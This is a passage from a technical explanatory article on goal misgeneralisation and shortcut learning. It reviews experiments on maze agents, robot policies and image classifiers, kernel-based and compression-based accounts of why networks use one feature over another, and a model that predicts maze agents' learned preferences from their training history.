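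Recent robots provide a closer parallel, although they learn mainly from recorded demonstrations rather than rewards. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Each simulated scene had one usual target. When the researchers asked for a different object that was visible and within reach, the robots still went for the usual one in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13%. Two of the systems behaved similarly on real robots.

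The robots mostly succeeded in picking up the wrong object, so they had not lost their skills. Probes could recover the requested object from the robots' internal activity with high accuracy, but this information had little influence on which object they chose, as with the features in the first section that networks represent but do not use. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a robot policy that reached for a bottle of salad dressing in its usual place after the researchers had removed it, much as the maze agent went to the corner where the cheese used to be.

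### How much variety is enough?

The obvious remedy is to train on situations in which the proxy fails. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed at random. Agents generalised far better when just 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin, and larger shares helped more. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and their agents then found it wherever it was. They moved the coin in steps of 10% of the level's length, so it was away from the very end in about two thirds of levels. This changed the coin's position less than random placement did, but in far more levels than 2%.

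In Monster Gridworld, longer training episodes were enough to prevent goal misgeneralisation. Agents trained on 100-step episodes saw what happens after the monsters have gone, and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

The cheese maze required more varied training. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top-right corner and gradually enlarged this region from 1 to 16 squares across. The agents improved, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. One explanation is that a larger region rules out some proxies but not others. With a five-by-five region, an agent that always goes to the exact corner would miss the cheese in most training mazes, but one that goes to the top-right area and looks for cheese there would succeed in all of them.

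Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured what share of training levels must separate the goal from the proxy for ordinary training to produce an agent that pursues the goal. In their own version of the cheese maze and in keys and chests, agents misgeneralised until the share reached about 10%, so the 2% figure from CoinRun is not a safe guide for other environments.

They also proved that a small share may not be enough. Suppose that the total reward in any level lies between 0 and 1, and that a proportion α of training levels separate the proxy from the goal. An agent that follows the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training is never perfect and may stop at any policy whose average score is within some small ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, training could therefore end with a policy that always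 follows the proxy, though the proof doesn't show that it will.

As with the red and round objects, more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the proxy's average loss depends on α and not on the number of levels. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) argues similarly that more data reduces robots' use of shortcuts only if it adds the relevant variation. Jiang and colleagues' results fit this. They replaced the robots' instructions with random sentences and measured how often the robots still did the original task. The robots succeeded 49% to 87% of the time in a set of tasks where the scene usually reveals the target. They succeeded only 4% to 12% of the time in a set where several tasks share the same scene, because they had needed the instructions in training and had come to depend on them.

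The size of α is not the only factor, however. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, so the proxy goal was to reach the dish. Separating the cheese from the dish in about 1% of levels was enough to prevent misgeneralisation, a tenth of what the corner maze required. The two mazes may differ in how much reward a mistaken agent loses, but the agent also received the cheese and the dish as separate inputs, which may have made them easy to tell apart. If so, how much variety is needed in training depends partly on how easily the network can pick up each feature.

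## Why does a network use one predictive feature rather than another?

How easily a network picks up a feature depends on how far a change made for one training example carries over to others. This is easiest to see in a network that turns each input *x* into a fixed representation *h*(*x*), a list of numbers, and outputs the weighted sum *w*·*h*(*x*). A gradient step on *x* adds a multiple of *h*(*x*) to the weights, so the output for another input *x*′ changes by

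Δ*f*(*x*′) = *η* × *g* × *h*(*x*)·*h*(*x*′)

Here *η* sets the size of the step, and *g* is larger the more the output for *x* needs to change. The inner product *h*(*x*)·*h*(*x*′) multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the network represents the two inputs similarly. Training on one input therefore also changes the output for inputs that the network represents similarly.

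This explains the scores of 0.8 and 0.2 in the first section, where redness counted as 2 and roundness as 1. The red disc is (2, 1), the red square (2, 0) and the blue disc (0, 1), so a training step on the red disc changes the red square's score four times as much as the blue disc's.

A full network also changes its representation during training, but a similar rule holds for any small step. We replace *h*(*x*) with a longer list that records, for every weight in the network, how much the output for *x* would change if that weight changed slightly. The inner product of two such lists is called the neural tangent kernel, *K*(*x*, *x*′). In extremely wide networks, the kernel stays almost constant during training, so we can solve the equations of training exactly. In networks of ordinary size, the kernel changes as they learn, so results that assume a constant kernel are only approximate.

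### A feature that is never wrong

The rule can make a network use a less reliable feature over a more reliable one. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers (*y*, 2*a*). The correct label is *y*, which is 1 or −1, and *a* is another property, also 1 or −1, that equals *y* in 95% of the examples. A linear model with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ predicts the label from the sign of *w*₁*y* + 2*w*₂*a*.

If both weights start at zero, the first gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the average product of its input and the label. This average is 1 for the first input and 2 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.8 for the second, so the weights become proportional to (1, 1.8). For a case with *y* = 1 and *a* = −1, the input is (1, −2) and the score is proportional to 1 − 3.6 = −2.6, so the model misclassifies it even though the first feature always matches the label.

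Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a general condition for this. Let *β*ᶜ be the strength with which the reliable feature contributes to the kernel, *β*ˢ the strength of the unreliable one, and *α* the share of examples in which the unreliable feature agrees with the label. The network learns the unreliable feature faster at the start of training if

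*β*ˢ(2*α* − 1) > *β*ᶜ

The strengths in our example are 4 and 1, the squares of the two scales, so the left side is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. The second feature would still dominate the first step if it agreed with the label only 63% of the time. If both features had a strength of 1, the second could never dominate, however often it agreed with the label.

Fazla and Hashemi's proof covers only the start of training and assumes that separate weights process the two features. They also observed the effect in ResNet50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background usually matches the bird. The network's response to the backgrounds alone settled much sooner than its response to the birds alone.

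### What longer training changes

If we keep training the linear model with a learning rate of 0.1, it eventually gets the exceptions right:

| Steps | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Score when *a* is right | Score when *a* is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| 70 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| 220 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| 36,000 | 7.4 | 0.7 | 8.8 | 5.9 |

(The scores are for *y* = 1.) Once the model scores most examples well, they contribute little to the gradient, so the few exceptions have more influence on it. The standard classifier loss used here keeps falling as correct scores grow, so the weights never stop growing. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of the weights approaches the max-margin solution, the dividing line that stays as far as possible from the nearest example. Any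 weight on the second input brings the exceptions closer to the line, so the max-margin solution gives that input no weight. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, make the same point with the same four kinds of example.

The second weight levels off at about 0.74 rather than shrinking to zero, while the first keeps growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. The second weight is a tenth of the first after about 36,000 steps, and a twentieth after about 57 million. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) gives the general rate of convergence as 1/log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this late phase as mostly increasing the size of the weights while slowly rotating their direction.

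Deep networks train for a limited time, so training may end long before they drop the unreliable feature, and they may never learn the reliable one properly. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for the way common features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains that once a network handles an example correctly using one feature, the example contributes little gradient for learning the others. A mild version occurs in our linear model, where the first weight is 1.0 after 70 steps but would be 1.8 without the second feature.

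The 2020 paper also gives a more extreme case. A two-layer network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate them, the network used both coordinates. After the points were shifted slightly, a straight line was enough, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. It still did not use both after longer training, with a different optimiser or architecture, or with several standard methods against overfitting.

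Even a linear model may keep the shortcut if it can memorise the exceptions. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a set-up much like our example, but scaled the unreliable feature by 10 and added 298 inputs of pure noise. The unreliable feature agreed with the label in about 90% of the 1,000 training examples and about 10% of the test examples. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified every training example correctly, but fewer than 40% of the test examples.

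Here the max-margin solution relies on the shortcut. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the reliable feature, so a model can use the shortcut to fit most examples with much smaller weights. It then fits each exception using that example's noise, which doesn't help with new exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens when there are few exceptions, enough noise inputs and a sufficiently large scale for the shortcut. The model can have fewer weights than training examples, so the problem is not limited to very large models.

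### Fast and slow patterns

The kernel also determines how quickly a network learns each part of its task. We can split the kernel into patterns of output across the training examples, called eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue. (The corresponding functions of the input are called eigenfunctions.) If the kernel stays constant and the loss is the squared error, then after training for time *t* at learning rate *η*, the remaining error along a pattern with eigenvalue *λ* is proportional to e^(−*ηλt*). The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first, a tendency called spectral bias.

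Our example has two patterns, with eigenvalues of about 4.84 and 0.16. The first nearly follows *a*. The second is close to the difference between *y* and *a*, which distinguishes the exceptions from the other examples. The model learns the first about 31 times as fast as the second.

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) prove a similar result for linear networks trained on clustered data. They assume that most examples belong to clusters defined by the shortcut, such as landbirds on land, and that the exceptions form much smaller clusters. Features that correspond to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster.

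These features can also keep more influence after training. Suppose the cluster centres are at right angles, each 1 unit from the origin. If a cluster contains a share *π* of the examples, training with squared error gives its direction a final weight of *π*/(*v* + *π*), where *v* is how much the examples vary around their centres. If *v* is 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09. If *v* is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. So the imbalance depends on how varied the examples are as well as on how rare the exceptions are.

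Lim and colleagues conclude that the tendency towards a large margin can't be the only cause of shortcuts. Puli and colleagues had proved that, in their set-up, a linear model with the same margin on every example uses only the reliable feature. Lim and colleagues show that a strong penalty on large outputs, which evens out the margins, leads to the same dividing line as squared error, and that this line can still favour the shortcut. The two results seem compatible, because Puli and colleagues' data contain an input that equals the label exactly, whereas every feature in Lim and colleagues' data varies within its cluster. Natural images are probably more like Lim and colleagues' data.

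### Predictivity and availability

The worked example changes the second feature's reliability and scale. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call the corresponding general properties predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how well a feature by itself indicates the right answer on the training data. Availability is how readily a network picks up and uses the feature, apart from how predictive it is.

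To vary the two separately, they generated examples from a core feature and a shortcut feature and embedded both in 100 input numbers. The core feature always had a predictivity of 0.9. The shortcut's predictivity was at most 0.9, but its scale could be many times larger than the core feature's. After training a network on 3,200 examples, they tested it on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features and measured how much more it relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier did. This difference, which they call the shortcut bias, can range from −1 to 1.

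When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in scale was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and one network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. The bias grew with the number of layers and was larger in networks with nonlinear units than in purely linear ones.

The same happened with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. The image network ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. The researchers also trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, where the bird's appearance predicted the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, the network's accuracy on birds in front of the "wrong" background fell much further than the best classifier's would have. Making the background smaller or removing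 its colour improved accuracy on these pictures, so the background's size and colour seem to help make it available.

Hermann and colleagues also use a kernel-based analysis to prove that two-layer linear networks are not biased towards available features, but that networks of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) are. When two features are equally predictive, the ReLU network always favours the more available one.

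The theorem doesn't contradict our linear model, which favours the second feature for its first 200 steps, because the theorem concerns the end of training and assumes that examples lie very close to the centre of their class. Under that assumption, the linear kernel has only one pattern with a non-zero eigenvalue, so changing a feature's availability rescales the network's output without changing its shape. Lim and colleagues consider the assumption risky because real examples vary a lot, and they find that cluster size affects even linear networks when the assumption fails. The ReLU result is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size, since the two features' effects first differ in the ninth derivative of the paper's measure.

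### When a longer rule pays for itself

A third account treats learning as compression. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, imagine sending someone the labels of a training set when they already have the inputs. We could send a rule for predicting the labels and then the extra information needed to correct its predictions. The total length of the message in bits is

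length of the rule + *N* × average cost per label

where *N* is the number of training examples. A short rule that is often wrong is cheap for small *N*, but its cost per label adds up. Marty and colleagues propose that networks behave roughly as if they chose the rule with the shortest total message.

For example, if a shortcut is right 95% of the time, correcting its errors takes about 0.29 bits per label. A rule that is always right but takes 1,000 bits more to describe gives a shorter total description after about 3,500 examples. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, this takes about 12,400 examples. If the shortcut never fails, as in the red-and-round room, the longer rule never gives a shorter total, however much data there is.

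Marty and colleagues tested the proposal on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as smaller or larger than 5. In one set of experiments, the digit's colour was a simple but less reliable cue. Networks relied mostly on the colour when trained on few images and mostly on the digit's shape when trained on many.

In another set, each image also carried a small watermark that predicted the label better than the shape did, but networks had to memorise many different watermarks to use this feature. With a moderate amount of data they relied on the shape, and with more data they switched to the watermarks. So more data can also move a network away from the feature its designers intended, if another feature is more complicated but more predictive in training.

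Across the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched more gradually than the theory predicts, using some of both features near the switching point. The theory also considers only rules that use a single feature, while real tasks usually involve many features that each help a little. The high correlation is good evidence that the trade-off matters in simple cases, but we don't yet know how well it predicts results in larger ones.

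### Architecture, parameterisation or optimiser?

Researchers often summarise these results by saying that networks have a simplicity bias, meaning a tendency to learn simple rules before or instead of complicated ones. They disagree about where it comes from. The traditional explanation is the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The most common one is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches of examples. Lai and Jin (2025), in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, review several challenges to this explanation:

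- Geiping and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on all the data at once instead of in random batches, with explicit penalties to compensate. It reached 95.67% accuracy on a standard image task, about as good as a well-tuned SGD baseline.
- Chiang and colleagues trained networks without using gradients at all and got test accuracies comparable to those from SGD.
- Valle-Pérez and colleagues studied how settings of the weights correspond to functions, and found that the functions networks were more likely to learn tended to be simpler.
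- Teney and colleagues found that networks with random weights already favour functions of a particular complexity, which depends on choices such as the type of unit. They conclude that the bias comes from the parameterisation, meaning the way the weights determine the function.

Networks with the same test accuracy can rely on different features, so the first two results are weaker evidence about feature choice than they may seem.

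Studies that change only the optimiser are more informative on this question. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. SGD moves the weights furthest in the directions where the gradient is strongest. Muon rescales each update so that the weights move about equally far in all the gradient's directions. In simple linear networks, SGD learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest, while a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same rate.

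They then trained image networks on handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel, whose position also gave away the digit. Networks trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape alone for longer than those trained with Muon. When the pixel and the shape pointed to different digits, the network trained with SGD more often followed the shape, and the one trained with Muon more often followed the pixel. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, the network trained with Muon learned the shape better than the one trained with SGD. These results contradict earlier claims that SGD's simplicity bias makes it worse than Muon at avoiding shortcuts. Which optimiser does better depends on whether the intended feature is the stronger one.

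Learning one feature at a time can also help a network find structure that different examples share. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, to count in a circle from 1 to 8 in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The transformer trained with SGD handled steps of −2, which were not in the training data, almost as well as steps of 2, but the one trained with Muon did poorly on steps of −2. In another task, a linear network had to connect seven kinds of input with seven kinds of output, but the training data paired each input with only two of the outputs. SGD found a solution that worked for all the combinations, while the simplified Muon memorised the ones in the training data.

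The optimiser matters, since changing it alone changed which feature the network used. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Hermann and colleagues changed the bias by changing only the depth or the type of unit. Most plausibly, the architecture and the data determine how strong each feature is, and the optimiser determines how much differences in strength affect which feature the network uses. However, the experiments with Muon are small, and Dragutinović and colleagues leave open how it affects larger models.

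### Can we tell in advance which feature is simple?

Simplicity bias can explain why a network uses one feature rather than another only if we can determine which feature is simpler before seeing which one the network uses. If "simple" just means "whatever the network learns first", the explanation is circular.

Measures of simplicity that ignore the network can be misleading. A single pixel's brightness is surely a simpler property than the shape of a handwritten digit, but a network trained with SGD learned the shape first when the pixel was faint. The shape covers many more pixels, which makes it a stronger signal for gradient descent. Harshay Shah and colleagues, whose work Lai and Jin also review, did find that networks preferred the simpler feature in a case where one was clearly simpler. One input separated the classes with a single threshold, while another needed two. Networks used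 the first input even when it gave a smaller margin.

Measuring features relative to a particular network brings us closer to an answer. Hermann and Lampinen found that, of two equally predictive features, a network usually came to represent the one a linear probe could read out more easily before training. Lim and colleagues measure availability by how well a labelling matches the patterns the network's kernel learns fastest. In ResNet-18, the labels suggested by shortcuts had higher availability than the correct labels on both Waterbirds and a dataset of celebrity faces. However, they took these shortcut labels from the trained network's predictions, so the results show that the network had learned something highly available but don't show that we could have identified it beforehand. They also note that the measure may miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

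Marty and colleagues' measure comes closest to a real prediction. They estimate the length of a rule by training the same kind of network on data where only one feature is informative and adding up its extra errors before it has learned the rule. A simple rule is then one that this network learns from few examples. This definition is partly circular, since it uses learning speed to explain learning, but it is still informative because they measure each feature alone and then predict which one the network will use when both are present. We still need to know which features to compare, and nobody has a complete list for natural data. Fazla and Hashemi avoid this problem by leaving the strengths of the two features in their theory unknown.

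### One concept in different contexts

Under the inner-product rule, it also matters whether a network represents a feature the same way in different situations. If it represents roundness the same way for red and blue objects, what it learns about red circles will carry over to blue ones. Otherwise, it may have to learn about circles again for each colour.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study how this consistency develops during training. They consider red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. The difference between a network's average representations of red squares and red circles gives a direction for "shape" among red objects, and blue objects give another. The researchers measure how well these directions align by the cosine of the angle between them, *α*, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. (This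 *α* has nothing to do with the share of examples above.)

Alignment determines how well a probe for shape, trained only on red objects, works on blue ones. Suppose the average blue square and the average blue circle are four standard deviations apart. According to the theory, the probe misclassifies about 2% of blue objects if *α* is 1, 16% if it is 0.5, and half if it is 0.

For a linear network with one hidden layer, they derive the alignment at the end of training:

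*α* = (1 − √(*ν*ₓ*ν*ᵧ)) / (1 + √(*ν*ₓ*ν*ᵧ))

Here *ν*ₓ is the ratio of how much the inputs depend on the particular combination of shape and colour to how much they depend on shape alone. *ν*ᵧ is the same ratio for the outputs the network learns to produce. If both are 0.25, the alignment is 0.6. If the outputs give the shape and the colour separately, *ν*ᵧ is zero and the alignment is perfect, whatever the inputs look like.

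In ReLU networks, the inputs matter more and the outputs less than in linear networks, so even perfectly separate labels lead to perfect alignment only if *ν*ₓ is at most 1. The theory also predicts that smaller starting weights lead to a higher peak in alignment during training, and that deeper networks end up with better alignment if the outputs are more consistent than the inputs. Yang and colleagues confirmed both predictions in small image networks, using 20 random seeds.

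They also prove that two common types of nonlinear unit can only preserve or weaken alignment at the point where they act. Prompted by this result, they temporarily substituted linear units for the nonlinear ones just before the layer they were measuring in Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google. Alignment improved for all 18 bilingual concepts they tested, such as the difference between English words and their Spanish translations. Probes generalised at least as well as before for 17 of the 18, although the average gain was only about one percentage point.

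The exact solutions depend on strong assumptions, including that the final layer is always optimal. The theory also assumes that the training data contains equal numbers of all four kinds of object, so it doesn't yet cover data in which two concepts always occur together.

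## Can the learned goal be predicted from the training history?

The theories in the previous section mostly describe a network that starts from zero or random weights and trains on one dataset. Developers usually train a model in several stages, and by the later stages it already responds to some features more than others. Brown and Young studied how this history shapes the goals of maze agents. They also built a small mathematical model that predicts an agent's preferences from a list of the objects it trained on.

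### 298 agents and 276 pairs of objects

Each maze is an 8 by 8 grid in which each square is a wall with probability 0.2. The agent sees the maze as a picture and earns a reward for reaching the goal object. This object is black, red or blue and is shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring, so there are twelve possible goals. Some agents train on one goal and others on two in sequence. Some training mazes also contain a distractor, a second object that is not the goal.

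After training, Brown and Young put each agent in a maze with two objects and recorded how often it reached each object first, or reached neither. They added a new colour (green) and two new shapes (circle and hollow diamond) for these tests, which brought the total to 24 objects. They tested all 298 agents on all 276 possible pairs.

Brown and Young summarised an agent's choices by giving each object an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. If one object scores 400 points more than another, the agent should choose it ten times as often. "Neither" is also rated as an option, with a score of zero.

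The scores are useful only if the agent's choices are consistent. An agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses would not fit any set of scores. Brown and Young tested for consistency by fitting the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and predicting the rest. Excluding near-ties, they predicted the preferred object correctly in 89.73% of cases. So most agents had a fairly stable ranking of objects, including objects they had never seen in training.

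Most objects scored below zero, meaning the agent usually ignored them. This is a little surprising, because without a distractor, an agent that went to any object would have earned full reward in training.

### Early values persist and block later ones

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour, but this depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least influence, and agents trained on black goals generalised along shape.

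Values learned in the first stage of training often survived the second. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, came to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young checked this across all the two-stage agents trained without distractors, comparing agents whose first goal had a certain feature with agents whose training differed only in having another feature in its place. The first group valued the feature much more, even though it played no part in their second stage.

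When the two goals had a feature in common, the second stage strengthened that feature and taught the agent less about the new one. For example, training on a red cross increased an agent's preference for crosses much less if the agent had already trained on a red object of another shape. Its preference for red grew instead. The order of the stages therefore mattered when the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

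This effect resembles what psychologists call blocking in animals. If an animal has already learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone that is later presented with the light. Brown and Young point out that their model closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model, which psychologists developed in the 1970s to explain such results. Blocking is also similar to gradient starvation, except that in blocking the easily learned feature comes from an earlier stage of training.

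### Latent policy gradients

The model, which Brown and Young call latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training changes those numbers. It has three parts.

The first gives each object a value. Let φ be a list of ten features, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the others. Let *w* be the list of ten adjustable numbers, called latent variables here because nobody observes them directly. The object's value is

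*v* = φ·*Sw*

where *S* is a ten-by-ten table called the saliency matrix. It controls how quickly the agent learns to value each feature, and it stays fixed during training.

The second part turns values into choices. If an object with value *v* is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability

*p* = e^*v* / (1 + e^*v*)

If there are two objects, the odds of choosing one over the other are e to the power of the difference between their values.

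The third part simulates training. At each stage, *w* moves by gradient ascent on

*J* = *p* + *τ* × *h*(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability of reaching the goal, and *h*(*p*) is its entropy, which is highest when *p* is ½. The entropy term stops the value from growing forever. Without a distractor, the gradient is

(1 − *τv*) × *p*(1 − *p*) × *S*ᵀφ

The last factor, *S*ᵀφ, gives the direction of the change, which is always the same for a given goal. The first factor becomes zero when *v* reaches 1/*τ*, so training stops there. The result is a projection: *w* moves in a straight line to the nearest point at which the goal's value equals 1/*τ*. If *w*₀ is the starting point, the new *w* is

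*w*₀ + (1/*τ* − φ·*Sw*₀) / |*S*ᵀφ|² × *S*ᵀφ

The next stage starts from this point and projects again with the new goal. (Brown and Young's simulation takes only 100 steps per stage, so the projection is an approximation.)

### Two projections by hand

An example with invented numbers shows how this produces persistence and blocking. Suppose the three features are shape A, red and black. Let *S* multiply shape A by 2 and the two colours by 1, let 1/*τ* be 5, and let *w* start at zero.

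We first train on a red A, so φ is (1, 1, 0) and *S*ᵀφ is (2, 1, 0), with a squared length of 5. The goal's value has to rise from 0 to 5, so we add *S*ᵀφ once and get *w* = (2, 1, 0). Multiplying by *S* gives feature values of 4 for shape A, 1 for red and 0 for black. Saliency counts twice because it scales both the change in *w* and the effect of *w* on the value. Given a choice between an A that isn't red and a red object with another shape, the odds are e³, or about 20 to 1, that this agent chooses the A.

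We then train on a black A. Its value is already 4 because of its shape, so it has to rise by only 1. The direction is now (2, 0, 1), again with a squared length of 5, so we add a fifth of it. This gives *w* = (2.4, 1, 0.2).

| Training | Value of shape A | Value of red | Value of black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red A | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Black A | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Red A, then black A | 4.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Black A, then red A | 4.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
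| Both at once | 4.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Red keeps its value of 1 because nothing in the second stage involves red. Black reaches 0.2 instead of 1 because the agent already goes to the black A for its shape, which leaves little to learn. If the second goal were a black B, the two goals would have no feature in common. Neither stage would affect what the agent learned in the other, so their order wouldn't matter.

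A distractor changes this, because the gradient also lowers the value of the distractor's features. In the model, a red distractor in the second stage could therefore undo some of the preference for red.

Brown and Young fitted the 55 adjustable entries of the real *S*, along with *τ* and a common starting value for *w*, to the agents' observed choices. Each feature's learning strength is its diagonal entry in the fitted *SS*ᵀ. The strengths are 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for both the ring and the plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. Red falls between the cross and the diamond, which agrees with the behaviour of the two agents trained on a red cross and a red diamond.

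The other entries of *SS*ᵀ describe what Brown and Young call feature confusion. For example, training on diamonds raises the value of circles, and training on crosses lowers the value of rings. This is a small example of the inner-product rule from the previous section, with *SS*ᵀ measuring how similarly the network treats two objects.

### How good are the predictions?

Brown and Young compared the model with simpler or otherwise different versions. They defined the loss as the gap between the predicted and observed probabilities of the three outcomes (one object, the other, or neither).

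| Model | Loss on held-out training histories | Loss on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents | Preferred object predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| Allows pairs of features to interact, but no confusion | 0.164 | 0.201 | 85.6% |
| No confusion between features | 0.179 | 0.207 | 84.2% |
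| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 | n/a |

(The last column uses models fitted to all the agents and leaves out near-ties. If we also disregard the runs in which the agent reached neither object, the top two figures fall to 79.0% and 78.6%.)

An agent's history clearly matters, since using only the last stage gives much worse predictions. The evidence that order matters is weaker. On held-out histories, the model without order information does almost as well as the full model, and the difference is smaller than the standard errors. This may be because order has little effect on the largest value, as in the invented example. There, training on both objects at once gives shape A a value of 4.4 instead of 4.8, so most choices that involve an A stay the same, and order mainly affects the smaller values of red and black.

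The test on two-stage agents is more informative about order, because both models make the same predictions for one-stage agents and differ only in how they combine stages. On this test, the full model's loss is about 8% lower. Brown and Young conclude that the effects of order are real but account for a fairly small share of the variation, and that their model may not yet describe them fully.

When fitted to all the agents, the model has a loss of 0.151. The loss falls to 0.125 if we instead choose the best feature values for each agent separately, using its observed choices, and to 0.092 if we choose a separate value for every object. Assuming that an object's value is the sum of its colour's and its shape's values therefore adds slightly more to the loss (0.033) than predicting those values from the training history does (0.026). Letting features interact helps when the model leaves out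 confusion, but Brown and Young didn't test a model with both interactions and confusion.

They trained each agent with only one random seed. They argue that the many similar combinations of goals partly make up for this, but we still can't tell how much of the error is due to luck. A model given only the list of goals could not predict differences between agents with identical training, such as the rare maze agent that went for a gem instead of a line.

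The experiments also cover just one network design, one reinforcement learning algorithm, one kind of maze and at most two stages. Even the harder tests in the table use the same objects, drawn in the same way. The model needs the choices of many trained agents before it can predict those of a new one, and training that many large language models would be very expensive.

### Shape in one maze, colour in another

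Brown and Young attribute the strong influence of shape to their convolutional network, a common design for images that applies the same small filters across the whole picture. But Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network, and their maze agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

The mazes differ in several ways that could explain this. In Langosco and colleagues' largest mazes, each square was only two or three pixels wide in the agent's view, which leaves little room for a shape. Brown and Young drew every square 16 pixels wide. But the size of the squares can't be the whole explanation, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek got a similar result with clearly visible shapes.

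The background also affected the agents' choices. On the usual textured backgrounds, agents were much more likely to choose a line over the yellow gem if the line was green than if it was red. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the backgrounds black, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. They think the textures, whose colours are spread unevenly over the three colour channels, affected which channel the agents used to find the line.

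Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background. The line appeared in only one colour channel, so they expected the agents to keep going for lines. But given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents went for each. They couldn't explain this result, which shows that their account in terms of channels is incomplete.

Research on image classifiers supports the same conclusion. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) is one source of the idea that convolutional networks prefer shape to colour. The researchers trained 15 copies of a network on ordinary photographs, changing only the random seed, and tested whether each copy matched an object to one with the same shape or one with the same colour. On average, the copies matched by shape 63% of the time, with a standard deviation of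 about 5 percentage points, although their accuracy on the original task was almost identical. Early in training, the average was 45%, a slight preference for colour.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, trained the same network design, ResNet50, separately on everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite images. They then measured how much accuracy each network lost when they disrupted shape, texture or colour. The network depended most on shape when trained on photographs, more on colour when trained on medical images, and more on texture when trained on aerial or satellite images.

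The training method also mattered. When Burgert and colleagues cut photographs into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, a ResNet50 trained with a basic method kept 28% of its accuracy, while one trained with a modern method kept 62%. These tests measure what information a classifier relies on rather than what goal an agent pursues, but they make it hard to treat a preference for shape as a fixed property of convolutional networks.

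We therefore can't use an agent's architecture alone to predict which feature it will follow. Brown and Young's *S* describes a network together with a training method and a particular way of drawing the objects, so we would have to measure it again for a different maze.

### Language models trained in stages

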